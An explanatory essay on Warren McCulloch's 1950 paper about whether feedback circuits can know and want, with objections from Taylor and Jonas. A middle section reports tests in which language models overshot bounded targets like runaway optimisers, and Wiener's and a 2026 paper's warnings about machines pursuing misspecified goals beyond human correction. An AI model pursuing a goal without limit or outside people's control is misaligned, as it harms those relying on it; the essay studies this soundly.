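# Warren McCulloch's "Machines That Think and Want" (1950) and whether machines can have desires

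## The essay, its author and its account of thinking

*Machines That Think and Want* (1950) is a twelve-page essay by the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) about how a brain can know and want things. It belongs to the first years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. McCulloch held that circuits of simple on-off relays can both know and want. This bears on whether machines can have desires because, if knowing and wanting depend on how the relays are connected and not on what they are made of, an artificial device could in principle do either.

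McCulloch opens by asking how we know anything about the world, whether particular events or general ideas, and how we desire anything. Desire in his sense covers food, drink and sex, and also the listener's wish for a discord to resolve and the mathematician's wish for a proof. These two questions had taken him from philosophy to psychology some twenty-five years before, and he then went on to physiology to find the mechanism. He remarks that twenty ideas which came to him at one a year "can be said in twenty minutes". The prose is so dense that a whole argument may take one sentence, and his other papers of the period are often the best guide to these arguments.

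In a 1960 lecture, McCulloch recalled studying philosophy and some psychology at Yale, then taking a master's degree in psychology at Columbia, where he worked on experimental aesthetics. According to the biographical note to his lecture *Where Is Fancy Bred?*, he qualified in medicine in 1927 and trained in neurology at Bellevue Hospital in New York. In 1934 he joined the Yale laboratory of the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne. The historian Lily Kay (2001) recounts in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind* that they put strychnine on small patches of the brains of cats and monkeys and recorded the electrical activity. They could work out a wiring diagram from the resulting maps. McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in 1941 to head its psychiatry department, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952.

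From 1946 he also chaired the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics named after the foundation that funded them. According to SNAC, a directory of archival collections, the attendees included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

The central idea of the new field was feedback. In negative feedback, the result of an action returns as a signal that reduces the remaining error, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm. In positive feedback, the result returns and renews the activity that produced it. A servo-mechanism uses negative feedback to bring something to a set value, and changing that value takes very little energy. A finger on the thermostat's dial, for example, can control a furnace. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*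 (1956), McCulloch stresses that only information about the outcome of the previous act has to return, not energy. In the 1950 essay, he explains memory by positive feedback and wanting by negative feedback.

### Publication and title

The essay first appeared on pages 39 to 50 of *Brain and Behavior*, a symposium volume that the psychologist Ward Halstead edited as volume 20, number 1, of the series *Comparative Psychology Monographs*. McCulloch reprinted it in 1965 in *Embodiments of Mind*, a collection of his papers. Its original title is uncertain. According to the acknowledgements of the 1965 collection, the essay was "originally entitled" "Brain and Behavior", but this may confuse it with Halstead's volume. In the bibliography to his paper on ethical robots, McCulloch listed the same twelve pages as "Machines that know and want". He also published a separate lecture titled *Brain and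 Behavior* in 1951, which covers some of the same material in plainer words.

Most of the essay is about brains, though its present title may suggest robots. It discusses the layers of the cortex, the reflex that turns the eyes, and the junctions between nerve cells. McCulloch uses man-made devices as comparisons, including the governor of a steam engine, the computer, and the wartime apparatus that aimed a shell at where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. He does not warn of dangerous machines, though he came closer to doing so in a lecture of September 1948, *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, which opens with an intellectual revolution that "threatens us, the thinkers, with technological unemployment". He said there that machines would replace brains as engines had replaced muscles, and that competition would compel people to foster the machines' evolution.

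### Signals as propositions

McCulloch compares a neuron to a telegraph relay. A signal trips it and it emits its own signal. Tripping and resetting take about a millisecond. Sometimes it takes several signals at once to trip a neuron, and some signals prevent it from firing. Since a neuron either fires or stays silent, its signal can convey to the next neuron only that something tripped it. McCulloch therefore calls the signal an atomic proposition, the smallest event that can be true or false. A pulse from the eye is true if light caused it and false if a thumb on the eyeball did. In his 1951 lecture, he compares a false signal to a telephone that rings because lightning has struck a pole.

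McCulloch had been working towards this for a quarter of a century. As a medical student he had imagined "psychons", mental events so simple that each either happens or does not, and each implies its own cause. In 1929, as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004) relates in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, it occurred to him that the all-or-none pulses of neurons might be these events. But he was stuck on closed loops, in which an event seemed to be one of its own causes, because he had no mathematics for them until he met Walter Pitts, a teenage logician, around the end of 1941.

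The essay's whole account of thinking rests on *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. The paper treats neurons as on-off relays wired together in what McCulloch called nets. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a fixed number of inputs trips a neuron, that a single inhibiting input blocks it, that the only significant delay is at the synapse (the junction between two neurons), and that the wiring never changes. For any net without loops, they could write a logical formula describing when each neuron fires. They could also build a net to fit any formula of the permitted kinds.

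One of their examples is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for an instant can feel hot, while a longer touch feels cold. Let h(t) and c(t) mean that the receptors for heat and cold fire at step t, and H(t) and C(t) that the neurons for felt heat and felt cold do. The net then obeys two rules:

H(t) if and only if h(t−1), or c(t−3) and not c(t−2)

C(t) if and only if c(t−2) and c(t−1)

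A pulse from the cold receptor followed by silence fires the neuron for felt heat, and two pulses in a row fire the neuron for felt cold. As Piccinini notes, McCulloch and Pitts offered this as a possible mechanism and did not claim it was the actual one. They also knew that real neurons are more complicated than their relays. Piccinini's more serious complaint is that McCulloch took the match between firing patterns and logical formulas as proof that the firings have mental properties, an inference Piccinini expects most readers to find fallacious. The complaint seems right. The calculus shows that a net can draw inferences once its signals mean something, but the meaning comes from a separate assumption, that a signal is about whatever normally causes it.

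In the essay McCulloch boils the calculus down to the case of two neurons, A and B, that lead to a third. In any millisecond A may fire alone, or B alone, or both, or neither. The third neuron either fires or stays silent in each of those four cases, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. McCulloch draws each one as an X with dots in the spaces between its arms, one space for each case and a dot wherever the third neuron fires. Five of the sixteen look like this:

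| Inputs that fire | A and B | A or B | A but not B | Contradiction | Tautology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| B alone | silent | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Both | fires | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Neither | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |

For eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, the third neuron must fire when neither input neuron does, so the net must contain a neuron that trips itself every millisecond. With that addition, nets of a few neurons can produce all sixteen functions, even if signals can only trip a neuron or prevent it from firing.

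McCulloch then claims that such nets "can compute any computable number", which he considers the most important point for psychologists. A number is computable, as the mathematician Alan Turing defined the term, if a machine that follows fixed rules and reads and writes marks on an endless tape can produce its digits one after another. McCulloch's claim is too strong as stated. A net of n relays has only 2ⁿ states, so without outside input it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. It could produce the repeating digits of 1/7, but not the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating cycle.

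According to the 1943 paper, nets compute the same numbers as Turing's machines if they have a tape and the means to read and mark it, but only some of those numbers without the tape. The essay omits this condition. Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts proved neither half of the 1943 claim, and that McCulloch himself later spread the stronger version. The logician Stephen Kleene eventually showed that nets without a tape are equivalent to a class of devices he named finite automata. The essay's passage on written records could have supplied the missing condition, since pencil and paper give a person an outside store, but McCulloch does not make the connection.

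### Information and certainty

McCulloch measures the information in the signals with a unit borrowed from Wiener. If each neuron is as likely to fire as not, any particular state of n independent neurons has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The amount of information is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of the probability, so the state of n neurons carries n units. A neuron that fires only when A and B both fire does so in one case in four. Its firing therefore carries 2 units (log₂ 4), compared with 1 from each input. But because it fires only a quarter of the time, it carries an average of about 0.81 units per millisecond across firing and silence. McCulloch concludes that nobody can get more information out of a brain than went into it.

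In practice far less information comes out. Each eye has about a hundred million receptors, and any of them may fail to fire in strong light and a moment later fire in almost none. The ganglion cells, which pass signals on to the brain, respond only when several receptors agree, and there are only about a million of these cells, according to the 1951 lecture. In McCulloch's account, the eye gives up information to gain certainty. Information is also lost on the way out to the muscles. A nerve of a thousand fibres has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but the muscle it drives has only a thousand possible tensions, or about 10 units of information.

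In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch reports his and Pitts's calculation for an impossibly good pianist, who strikes with every finger independently, ten times a second, at any of ten strengths. The pianist's output is about 2 units per millisecond, compared with an input of a hundred million at one eye. He considered this waste of information the first technically important difference between people and robots. Engineers of the time could not afford to run every computation along a hundred parallel paths and keep only the results that agreed, so no computer was as likely as a brain to work correctly in varied conditions.

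### Memory and ideas

In a net without loops, a signal refers to one moment. It implies a signal one step nearer the receptors a millisecond earlier, and so on back to the eye or ear. A loop removes this reference to a particular moment. In an example from McCulloch's 1951 lecture, a short rhythm fed into a ring of relays keeps circulating after the sound has stopped. A signal in the ring then implies only that the rhythm occurred at some time. The ring holds the form of the event only while the activity lasts.

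McCulloch writes that the old often have no memory except a signal circling in the brain, but that in young brains, use leaves a lasting trace. People also write things down, and computers store marks. He regards traces, writing and stored marks as substitutes for the circling signal, because each is useful only when it restarts the old pattern of signals. This regeneration is what he means by positive feedback in memory. With a written record, the circuit also runs outside the head, through the page and perhaps through other people, before it returns.

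To have a general idea of a square, and so recognise one wherever it appears, a brain must disregard place and size as well as date. McCulloch suggests two ways to do this. The brain can first bring the thing to a standard position, as the eyes do when they turn to centre an object. Or it can run through every version of the thing and take the average, which is the same whichever version it starts with. In the 1951 lecture McCulloch explains both methods with dogs. In the first, one alters any given dog step by step until it is a particular French poodle, and then says "dog". In the second, one makes all possible dogs out of it and averages their length, height and "barkiness".

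Turning an ear cannot shift a chord into a standard key, so McCulloch favours the second method for hearing. He supposes that the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave that passes through the cortex about ten times a second, sweeps the chord up and down the scale of pitch. He had little evidence for this. The auditory cortex looked so much like his circuit diagram that a colleague mistook one for the other, and listeners can distinguish about ten chords a second, which is close to the rate of the alpha rhythm. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head* McCulloch grants that the agreement in rate "may be entirely fortuitous".

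McCulloch admits even more openly that physiologists do not know what changes in the net during learning. His simplest hypothesis is that if a neuron C, too weak to trip R by itself, fires together with another neuron that can trip R, then C alone will be able to trip R from then on. He planned to train transparent flatworms and look through a microscope for the difference between "the scholar and the ignoramus".

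These implications give knowledge only of what has already happened, running from the cortex back to the light that fell on the eye. McCulloch says that if each step from brain to muscle were just as certain, people could deduce their deeds from their thoughts, and their thoughts from their sensations. But something may always intervene, and an intention falls short of an implication to the extent that it does. He says this is how we come to distinguish what we will from what we shall do.

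## McCulloch's case that a circuit can want

McCulloch starts his account of wanting with the reflex. When a load stretches a muscle, its receptors send impulses to the spinal cord, and after a single synapse other impulses return and shorten the muscle to nearly its former length. *Finality and Form in Nervous Activity*, a 1946 lecture that McCulloch published in 1952, lists similar circuits for blood pressure, breathing and body temperature. Each circuit measures one quantity and responds to the difference between that quantity's present value and the value the circuit restores. McCulloch calls the restored value the circuit's end, or goal, in a mechanical sense that does not require the reflex to foresee anything.

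The governor of a steam engine does the same for speed. Two balls hang from the top of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls fly outwards and pull up one end of a lever, which closes the throttle through an adjustable link. Moving the lever's pivot changes how strongly the governor responds to an error in speed. Changing the link's length changes the steady speed that the engine settles to.

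The figures below are invented. The governor is set to 100 revolutions a minute when the engine suddenly loses part of its load and speeds up to 120. Each correction comes a little late and overshoots, so the next error is half as large and in the opposite direction. Once the engine has settled, someone moves the link to a setting of 80.

| Event | Setting | Speed | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
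| Load drops | 100 | 120 | +20 | −30 |
| | 100 | 90 | −10 | +15 |
| | 100 | 105 | +5 | −7.5 |
| Engine settles | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Link moves | 80 | 100 | +20 | −30 |
| | 80 | 70 | −10 | +15 |
| | 80 | 85 | +5 | −7.5 |
| Engine settles | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The errors and corrections after the link moves are the same as before, but the engine now treats 100 as much too fast. Moving the link takes almost no energy compared with the work the engine does, which is why McCulloch classes the governor as a servo-mechanism. (A simple governor actually settles slightly off its setting when the load changes for good. McCulloch ignores this.)

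The gain is the ratio of the returning error to the error that caused it, which here is one half. With a gain of 1, the engine would swing between 80 and 120 forever. With a higher gain, the swings would grow until something broke or the parts reached their limits. McCulloch and Pitts (1948), in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, call this the intrinsic disease of negative feedbacks, in which "they cease to be negative". A mild example is a leg that starts bouncing when a person sits in certain positions.

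The brain uses the stretch reflex much as an operator uses the governor. It selects a length for the muscle, and the reflex brings the muscle to that length. McCulloch remarks that this kind of government, in which the ruler chooses the ends that the governed seek, "works wonderfully well". But something must also choose the brain's settings. He holds that only negative feedback can set the link of a governor to any purpose, so whatever chooses them must be another negative feedback circuit. The appetites are circuits of this kind.

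### Circuits through the world

McCulloch describes an appetite as a negative-feedback circuit that leaves the body and returns to it. His example in the 1946 lecture is a cat hunting a mouse. Impulses from the cat's empty stomach start the hunt, the hunt leads to a meal, and the full stomach stops the impulses. To catch the mouse, the cat must predict where it will be when she lands. She predicts from how most mice run, so any one mouse may escape by turning short. McCulloch writes in his paper on ethical robots that without circuits that pass through the environment, neither a man nor a machine would have "purposes beyond his internal rearrangement".

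The same scheme has to cover the mathematician's wish for a proof, with which the essay began. In McCulloch's account, the mathematician transforms a theorem step by step until it reaches the axioms, then cries "Aha!" and stops. He compares this with the reflex that turns the eyes towards an object and stops when the object is in the centre of view. The comparison is not close, because the eye's distance from its target is always available and determines which way the muscles should pull. Someone halfway through a proof has no such measure of how far there is to go, and may be one line from the end or using an approach that will never work. McCulloch's circuits therefore explain why a search stops better than they explain how it succeeds. The same is true of hunger, since an empty stomach keeps the cat hunting but does not guide her to a mouse.

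In their 1948 paper, McCulloch and Pitts sort negative feedback into three kinds. A homeostatic circuit keeps an internal quantity constant, a servo circuit takes its setting from outside, and an appetitive circuit passes through regions outside the system. They admit these distinctions are "a bit arbitrary". A thermostat, for example, is homeostatic if the room counts as part of the system and appetitive otherwise.

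### Willing and learning

McCulloch separates willing from knowing by pointing out that a hunt can fail. A signal implies its past cause, but an intention does not guarantee the deed, because something may intervene. In the 1946 lecture, he explains that other impulses can reach the neurons nearest the muscle by a shorter path and stop them. When someone reaches for a hot pan, for instance, the heat of the handle makes the hand jerk back. He therefore calls an intention an implication "with the proviso that nothing intervene".

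The asymmetry is less clean than McCulloch makes it. The eye's receptors can fire in near darkness or when a thumb presses on the eye, so inferring an event in the world from a signal also requires assuming that nothing else triggered the neuron. There is still a difference in time, because the event behind a signal has already happened, while a deed is still to come and a returning signal can correct it along the way. A theory of wanting based on feedback needs only this difference.

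Wanting is also part of McCulloch's account of learning. His first hypothesis, that a connection grows stronger when two neurons fire together, cannot by itself explain why animals repeat what works, because neurons also fire together during failed attempts. McCulloch adds a second hypothesis to account for this tendency to repeat successful behaviour, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike had called the law of effect. Under this hypothesis, the cells that become associated are those that were active together and were last in use when the animal reached its goal and the activity stopped.

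He compares learning to magnetising a bar of iron. The small magnets inside the bar turn with each force applied to them and stay where the last force leaves them. McCulloch and Pitts suggest that reaching the goal similarly ends the activity and leaves the cells to go on growing in their last pattern. Alternatively, a remote part of the brain might register satisfaction and send impulses to fix the right connections. They prefer the local explanation but see as yet "no way to prove it". McCulloch presents both hypotheses as guesses in the 1950 essay.

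One difficulty with the local explanation is that activity also stops when an animal gives up or falls asleep, and nothing in the cells themselves would distinguish this from success. McCulloch says another worry troubled his dreams. A net that learns as iron is magnetised might continue the series 1, 2, 3 correctly without ever arriving at the rule behind it, which could be the whole numbers or the primes.

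### Wants that stop and goals that do not

The whole account rests on the premise that "purposive acts cease when they reach their ends." Taken literally, this is false even of the governor, which stops correcting the engine's speed but keeps working as long as the engine runs. The premise makes sense if it means that the activity an error drives will stop when the error reaches zero.

Even then, some purposes do not fit the theory. For example, McCulloch and Pitts observe at the end of their paper that a hungry man may find food, but scientists cannot hope for a feedback that would give them a complete and true account of the world. One could treat a scientist's curiosity as a series of smaller wants, each ending with the result of an experiment, but the theory would then have to explain why a new want keeps following the last.

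A machine that maximises something without limit is a harder case for McCulloch's definition. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, 25 degrees is an error, but for a machine whose goal is to make the room as hot as possible, no temperature is high enough. It stops only when the fuel runs out or the furnace fails. By McCulloch's definition, this machine has no end and so no purpose. This seems too strict, since a person who wants as much money as possible surely wants something.

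Maximising is not in itself the trouble with such a machine, because a maximiser can have a bounded goal if the quantity it maximises has a peak. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), discusses a model in which an animal acts to reduce its "drive", the gap between its current internal state and a stable one. Keramati and Gutkin, who designed the model, turned it into a problem of maximising reward. Eating then brings positive reward while the animal is hungry and negative reward once it is full.

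Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has built AI tests based on this contrast between bounded and unlimited goals. He draws on biology and economics and does not refer to McCulloch. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, describes simulated worlds in which an agent loses points if the food or water in its body falls too low or rises too high. In one version the agent can also collect gold, which has no upper limit. An agent that gathers all it can of everything will fail the food test. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, Pihlakas argues that bounded goals are safer because an agent with an optimal zone to aim for has less incentive to do anything extreme.

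In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps each. At each step, the model was shown the level of a quantity whose target was 100 and chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the level, and random changes of a few units moved it up or down. If the model overshot the target, it could only wait for the level to drift back. It also received a reward that decreased as the level moved away from the target in either direction.

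Both models mostly stayed close to the target when there was one quantity, but with two independent quantities both sometimes pushed one of them well past its target. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35 at the next four steps, and 325 at step 99. It finished 10,978 above the target of 100 for that quantity and only 3 above for the other. In another run, the same model did well for about forty steps but finished 227 too high. The lapse they print for Claude 3.5 Haiku was much milder, at most 15 above the target.

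In a further test, two quantities had no upper limit, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so a balance between the two was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its whole allowance into the first quantity from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models succeeded to the end in some trials but usually did not recover once they had gone wrong.

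Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, so the printed runs show what can happen but not how often. They think the behaviour resembles that of runaway optimisers, though they also suggest that the models may have been imitating their own recent actions. The regular steps of five in the worst run fit imitation at least as well as a wish for more. In McCulloch's terms, the model's output fed back into it and produced more of the same, which is positive feedback, while the growing error had almost no effect. The run is weak evidence that the model wanted anything without limit.

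### Who sets the ends

The brain sets the length of a muscle, much as an operator sets the speed of an engine. In his paper on ethical robots, first read in September 1952, McCulloch asks how machines could acquire ends from one another. He imagines machines with two built-in desires, to play and to win. A machine that wants a game sends out a call, and if another answers, they play chess. The machine hasn't been told the rules, but its opponent quits when it makes an illegal move, and because it wants to go on playing, it learns to avoid such moves. Under the learning rule, which McCulloch takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, failure disrupts the machine's internal state and success leaves it unchanged.

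In the abstract, McCulloch says that even this assumes too much. If opponents also quit when a beginner makes too many losing moves, the machine will learn what winning is and play to win. The designer would then have to build in only the desire to play.

McCulloch calls this machine ethical because its rules of conduct grow out of its dealings with others. A moral machine is given the rules in its program, as a revealed religion gives them to a believer. A virtuous machine is wired so that it cannot break the rules. All three may play equally well, but only the ethical machine can learn Go or checkers from the society around it. McCulloch considers it free, since its makers neither told it what it ought to do nor made misconduct impossible. He thinks people are virtuous in the natural reactions that keep them alive, moral in what their families teach them, and ethical only as far as life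 in society has educated them.

The ethical machine's freedom leaves it uncertain of the rules. At first it will conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, and it will suffer "consternation" the first time its opponent castles. It can correct that mistake, but McCulloch admits that if an opponent cheats consistently, the machine will take the cheating to be one of the rules. He adds that politicians, whom he calls "practicing sociologists", know this phenomenon. More practice would not help, because the machine's only evidence about the rules is what its opponents do and accept. For the same reason, an illegal move that opponents regularly fail to notice would count as legal, though McCulloch does not mention this. "Ethical" here means only that the machine learned its conduct from society. McCulloch says at the start of the paper that science has nothing to contribute to questions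 of good and evil.

Wiener worried about ends that people give to machines directly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. He also warns that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener writes that if a machine works too fast for people to interrupt it, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

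Wiener's argument about speed is an argument about feedback. People adjust what they do by seeing the results so far, and being able to switch off a machine is of little use if they find out too late that they should. He compared people in that position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. He also thought that a machine's makers would not always understand what it was doing. Programs of the time could already beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

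Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963), takes another example from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills their son at the factory where he works, and a man from the factory offers them £200 in sympathy. Wiener expected learning machines to follow their goals as literally as the paw grants wishes. A machine that plays a war game for victory will pursue victory even if this means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory rules that out.

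These examples have different faults. The broom and the bottle factory lacked a stopping point, and a bounded goal, such as a full tub or a fixed number of bottles, would have helped. But the wish for £200 is already bounded, and the paw grants exactly that much. The war machine, too, can stop once it has won. A bound limits how much of something a machine will pursue but not the damage done along the way, so McCulloch's kind of want, which ends when it is satisfied, does not protect against a badly chosen goal.

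*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a mathematical counterpart to Wiener's warning. It concerns an agent that maximises a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people value. A sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about those values. With a less capable agent, even a modest proxy can produce better results than no proxy. The danger therefore depends on the agent's ability as well as on the error in its goal. Wiener likewise wrote that machines become more dangerous as they become more efficient.

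Wiener's remedy was to keep people inside the circuit. In *God and Golem*, he writes that we usually compare our progress with what we expected as we go, so that "the feedback goes through us" and we can turn back in time. He would have hated to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle for taking control. Opponents who quit are a similar safeguard for McCulloch's chess machine, but only against misconduct that they recognise and object to. Wiener saw the same limit in the failsafe devices then in fashion as a protection against atomic war, which were useful against dangers that someone had already understood but of very little value against others.

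## Whether feedback is enough for purpose or desire

McCulloch credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) with the idea that a feedback circuit gives a device an end. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to rescue the notion of purpose, which scientists had come to distrust because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist, and Julian Bigelow was an engineer who had worked with Wiener on aiming anti-aircraft guns. The paper defines behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, and divides it in four steps. Each step after the first divides only the behaviour that passed the previous one.

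| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | A running animal | A thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Is the behaviour directed to a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the act under way? | An amoeba following a source | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object aim at a predicted position? | A cat chasing a mouse | The amoeba |

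"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock does not count as purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement does not head for any final condition. A gun does not count either, since someone can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does, because seeking a target is part of how it works.

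Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this definition is vague, but they keep it because of how voluntary action works. A person who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They suggest that physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the current sets off the pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

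Rosenblueth and colleagues' most useful example is a failure of feedback. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot by more each time, as a governor does when its gain is too high. People with damage to the cerebellum show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists can test this claim about a particular organ, whereas the definition of purpose alone gives them no such claim to test.

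They also rank predictions by order. The cat predicts only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. They guess that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates people from other mammals.

### Behaviour and wiring

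All of this describes objects from the outside. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately leave out the object's structure because animals and machines look very different inside, where animals, for example, are largely protein and machines largely metal. McCulloch leaves out only the material. He still needs to know how the components are connected, which he could not have learned from a description of behaviour.

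The difference matters when two mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Suppose one heater runs on a thermostat and another on a timer set to suit the usual weather. In an ordinary week both may keep a room near 20 degrees. Anyone who looks inside can see that only the thermostat has a feedback circuit. An outside observer has to create unusual conditions, such as by opening a window in January, and see which heater makes up for the lost heat.

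McCulloch's approach also explains the snake's strike better. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the strike purposeful but too fast for feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, suggests they used "feedback" in two senses, for a signal that starts an act and for signals that keep correcting it. McCulloch could say more simply that the strike is part of a longer circuit, which starts with the snake's hunger and stops when it has eaten.

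### Richard Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the 1943 definitions covered far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argues that a perfectly still object would be "behaving" if things around it moved. His best examples, which Nahas relates, concern purpose. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it keeps stopping at the same place, the wheel reaches a definite final condition. So does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. By the definition, both have become purposeful, though the only changes are the added weight and the breakdown.

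Taylor also objected that some goals do not exist. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, but there may be no Grail for them to reach a correlation with. An embryo develops towards an adult form that does not exist yet. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had raised a similar difficulty in 1918 with the example of a person hunting for a pin. The person is not after any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is none in the room.

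A third objection concerns how anyone knows what a machine's goal is. A torpedo that hits a ship ends up against the hull, but it also ends up at a certain depth and in pieces. Taylor argued that people who single out one of these results as the goal are tacitly relying on human purposes, in this case those of the navy that launched the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year and accepted the example of the weighted wheel. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and the compass needle as examples. They also insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without studying the inside of the acting object. They illustrated this with a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour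 if sensors and controls were steering instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens with this passage.

For the man on the road, it makes very little difference whether a murderous driver or a set of sensors and controls is steering the car at him. The differences appear in other circumstances. The driver may continue on foot if the car breaks down, and may give up the chase on recognising a friend. The sensors and controls will do neither unless someone has built them to. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that this is only more behaviour, and that a machine which did all the same things would deserve the same description. But they also accepted that a wheel with a lump of lead in it has a purpose. If it does, then showing that a machine has a purpose shows almost nothing about whether it wants anything.

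They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of his own, and he conceded the point. In his rejoinder he explained purposeful behaviour by the fact that the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. Taylor says that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. He added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. This counts against the rule that purpose must be recognisable from the act.

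Taylor's account explains purpose in terms of desire but does not explain desire, so it does not settle whether machines can have desires. His chair example also makes it harder to exclude machines. If a desire need not be felt or thought about, he needs some other reason to deny that a governor's setting is a very simple desire.

### The objections applied to McCulloch

McCulloch's version avoids the first objection. Gravity pulls a weighted wheel directly to its resting place, and nothing in the wheel measures its distance from that place and sends back a signal. The broken clock and the compass needle have no such signal either. McCulloch argues that information, not energy, travels round a feedback circuit, and this gives him a principled way to exclude things that merely come to rest.

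The Grail is not a serious problem for McCulloch either, because he defines an end as a state of the circuit, and a circuit can keep running when nothing in the world would bring it to rest. A cat with an empty stomach hunts whether or not there are mice. To distinguish a search for the Grail from an equally hopeless search for a unicorn, he would have to say what would stop each one. His theory of general ideas offers a way. If a net can recognise a square of any size in any place, it could in principle compare its input with a stored pattern and stop only at a match. The two searches would then use different stored patterns, though neither object exists. McCulloch does not develop this idea, and he had no evidence that brains work this way.

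The third objection is much harder for McCulloch to answer. He takes the governor's end to be a steady engine speed. But suppose the belt driving the governor's shaft begins to slip, so that the shaft turns too slowly. The governor will open the throttle until the shaft regains its old speed, and the engine will then run too fast. An engineer would call this a malfunction, because the engineer wanted a steady engine, but the circuit is working as it always has. It restores the speed of the shaft, and it restores the speed of the engine only while the two speeds stay in proportion. In calling engine speed the governor's end, McCulloch relies on the engineer's purpose, as Taylor said.

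The best reply is that the exact goal is uncertain in animals too. In McCulloch's example a full stomach stops the hunt, and presumably a stomach full of something with no food value would also stop it, at least for a while. If uncertainty about the exact goal shows that governors have none, it seems to show the same about cats, yet nobody concludes that cats do not want food. But a cat that keeps filling its stomach with the wrong thing will starve, whatever anyone wants from the cat, whereas a governor with a slipping belt has gone wrong only by the standards of the people who use the engine.

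### Hans Jonas on need

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Martin Heidegger, based his 1953 criticism of cybernetics on this difference. According to Nahas, Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo, for example, serves the purpose of the people who fire it.

Jonas considers a pilot who steers a ship with the help of instruments and motors. The purpose is the pilot's, and nobody supposes that he and the ship have merged into a single thing with one purpose. If a servo-mechanism takes over the steering, the cybernetician has to say that the purpose now lies in the sensors, the rudder and the connection between them. If that were right, the human pilot's purpose would be no more than a connection between his eyes and hands. Jonas replies that such a connection explains how the pilot holds the course, but not why he is sailing.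 A pilot who merely follows orders does act like a robot, but then the purpose is his commander's. The explanation must eventually reach someone who has purposes of their own.

Jonas traces purpose to life. An organism must keep acting to stay in existence, so its existence depends on what it does. In his words, "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal". A thermostat has no such need, because it continues to exist even if it fails to keep the room warm.

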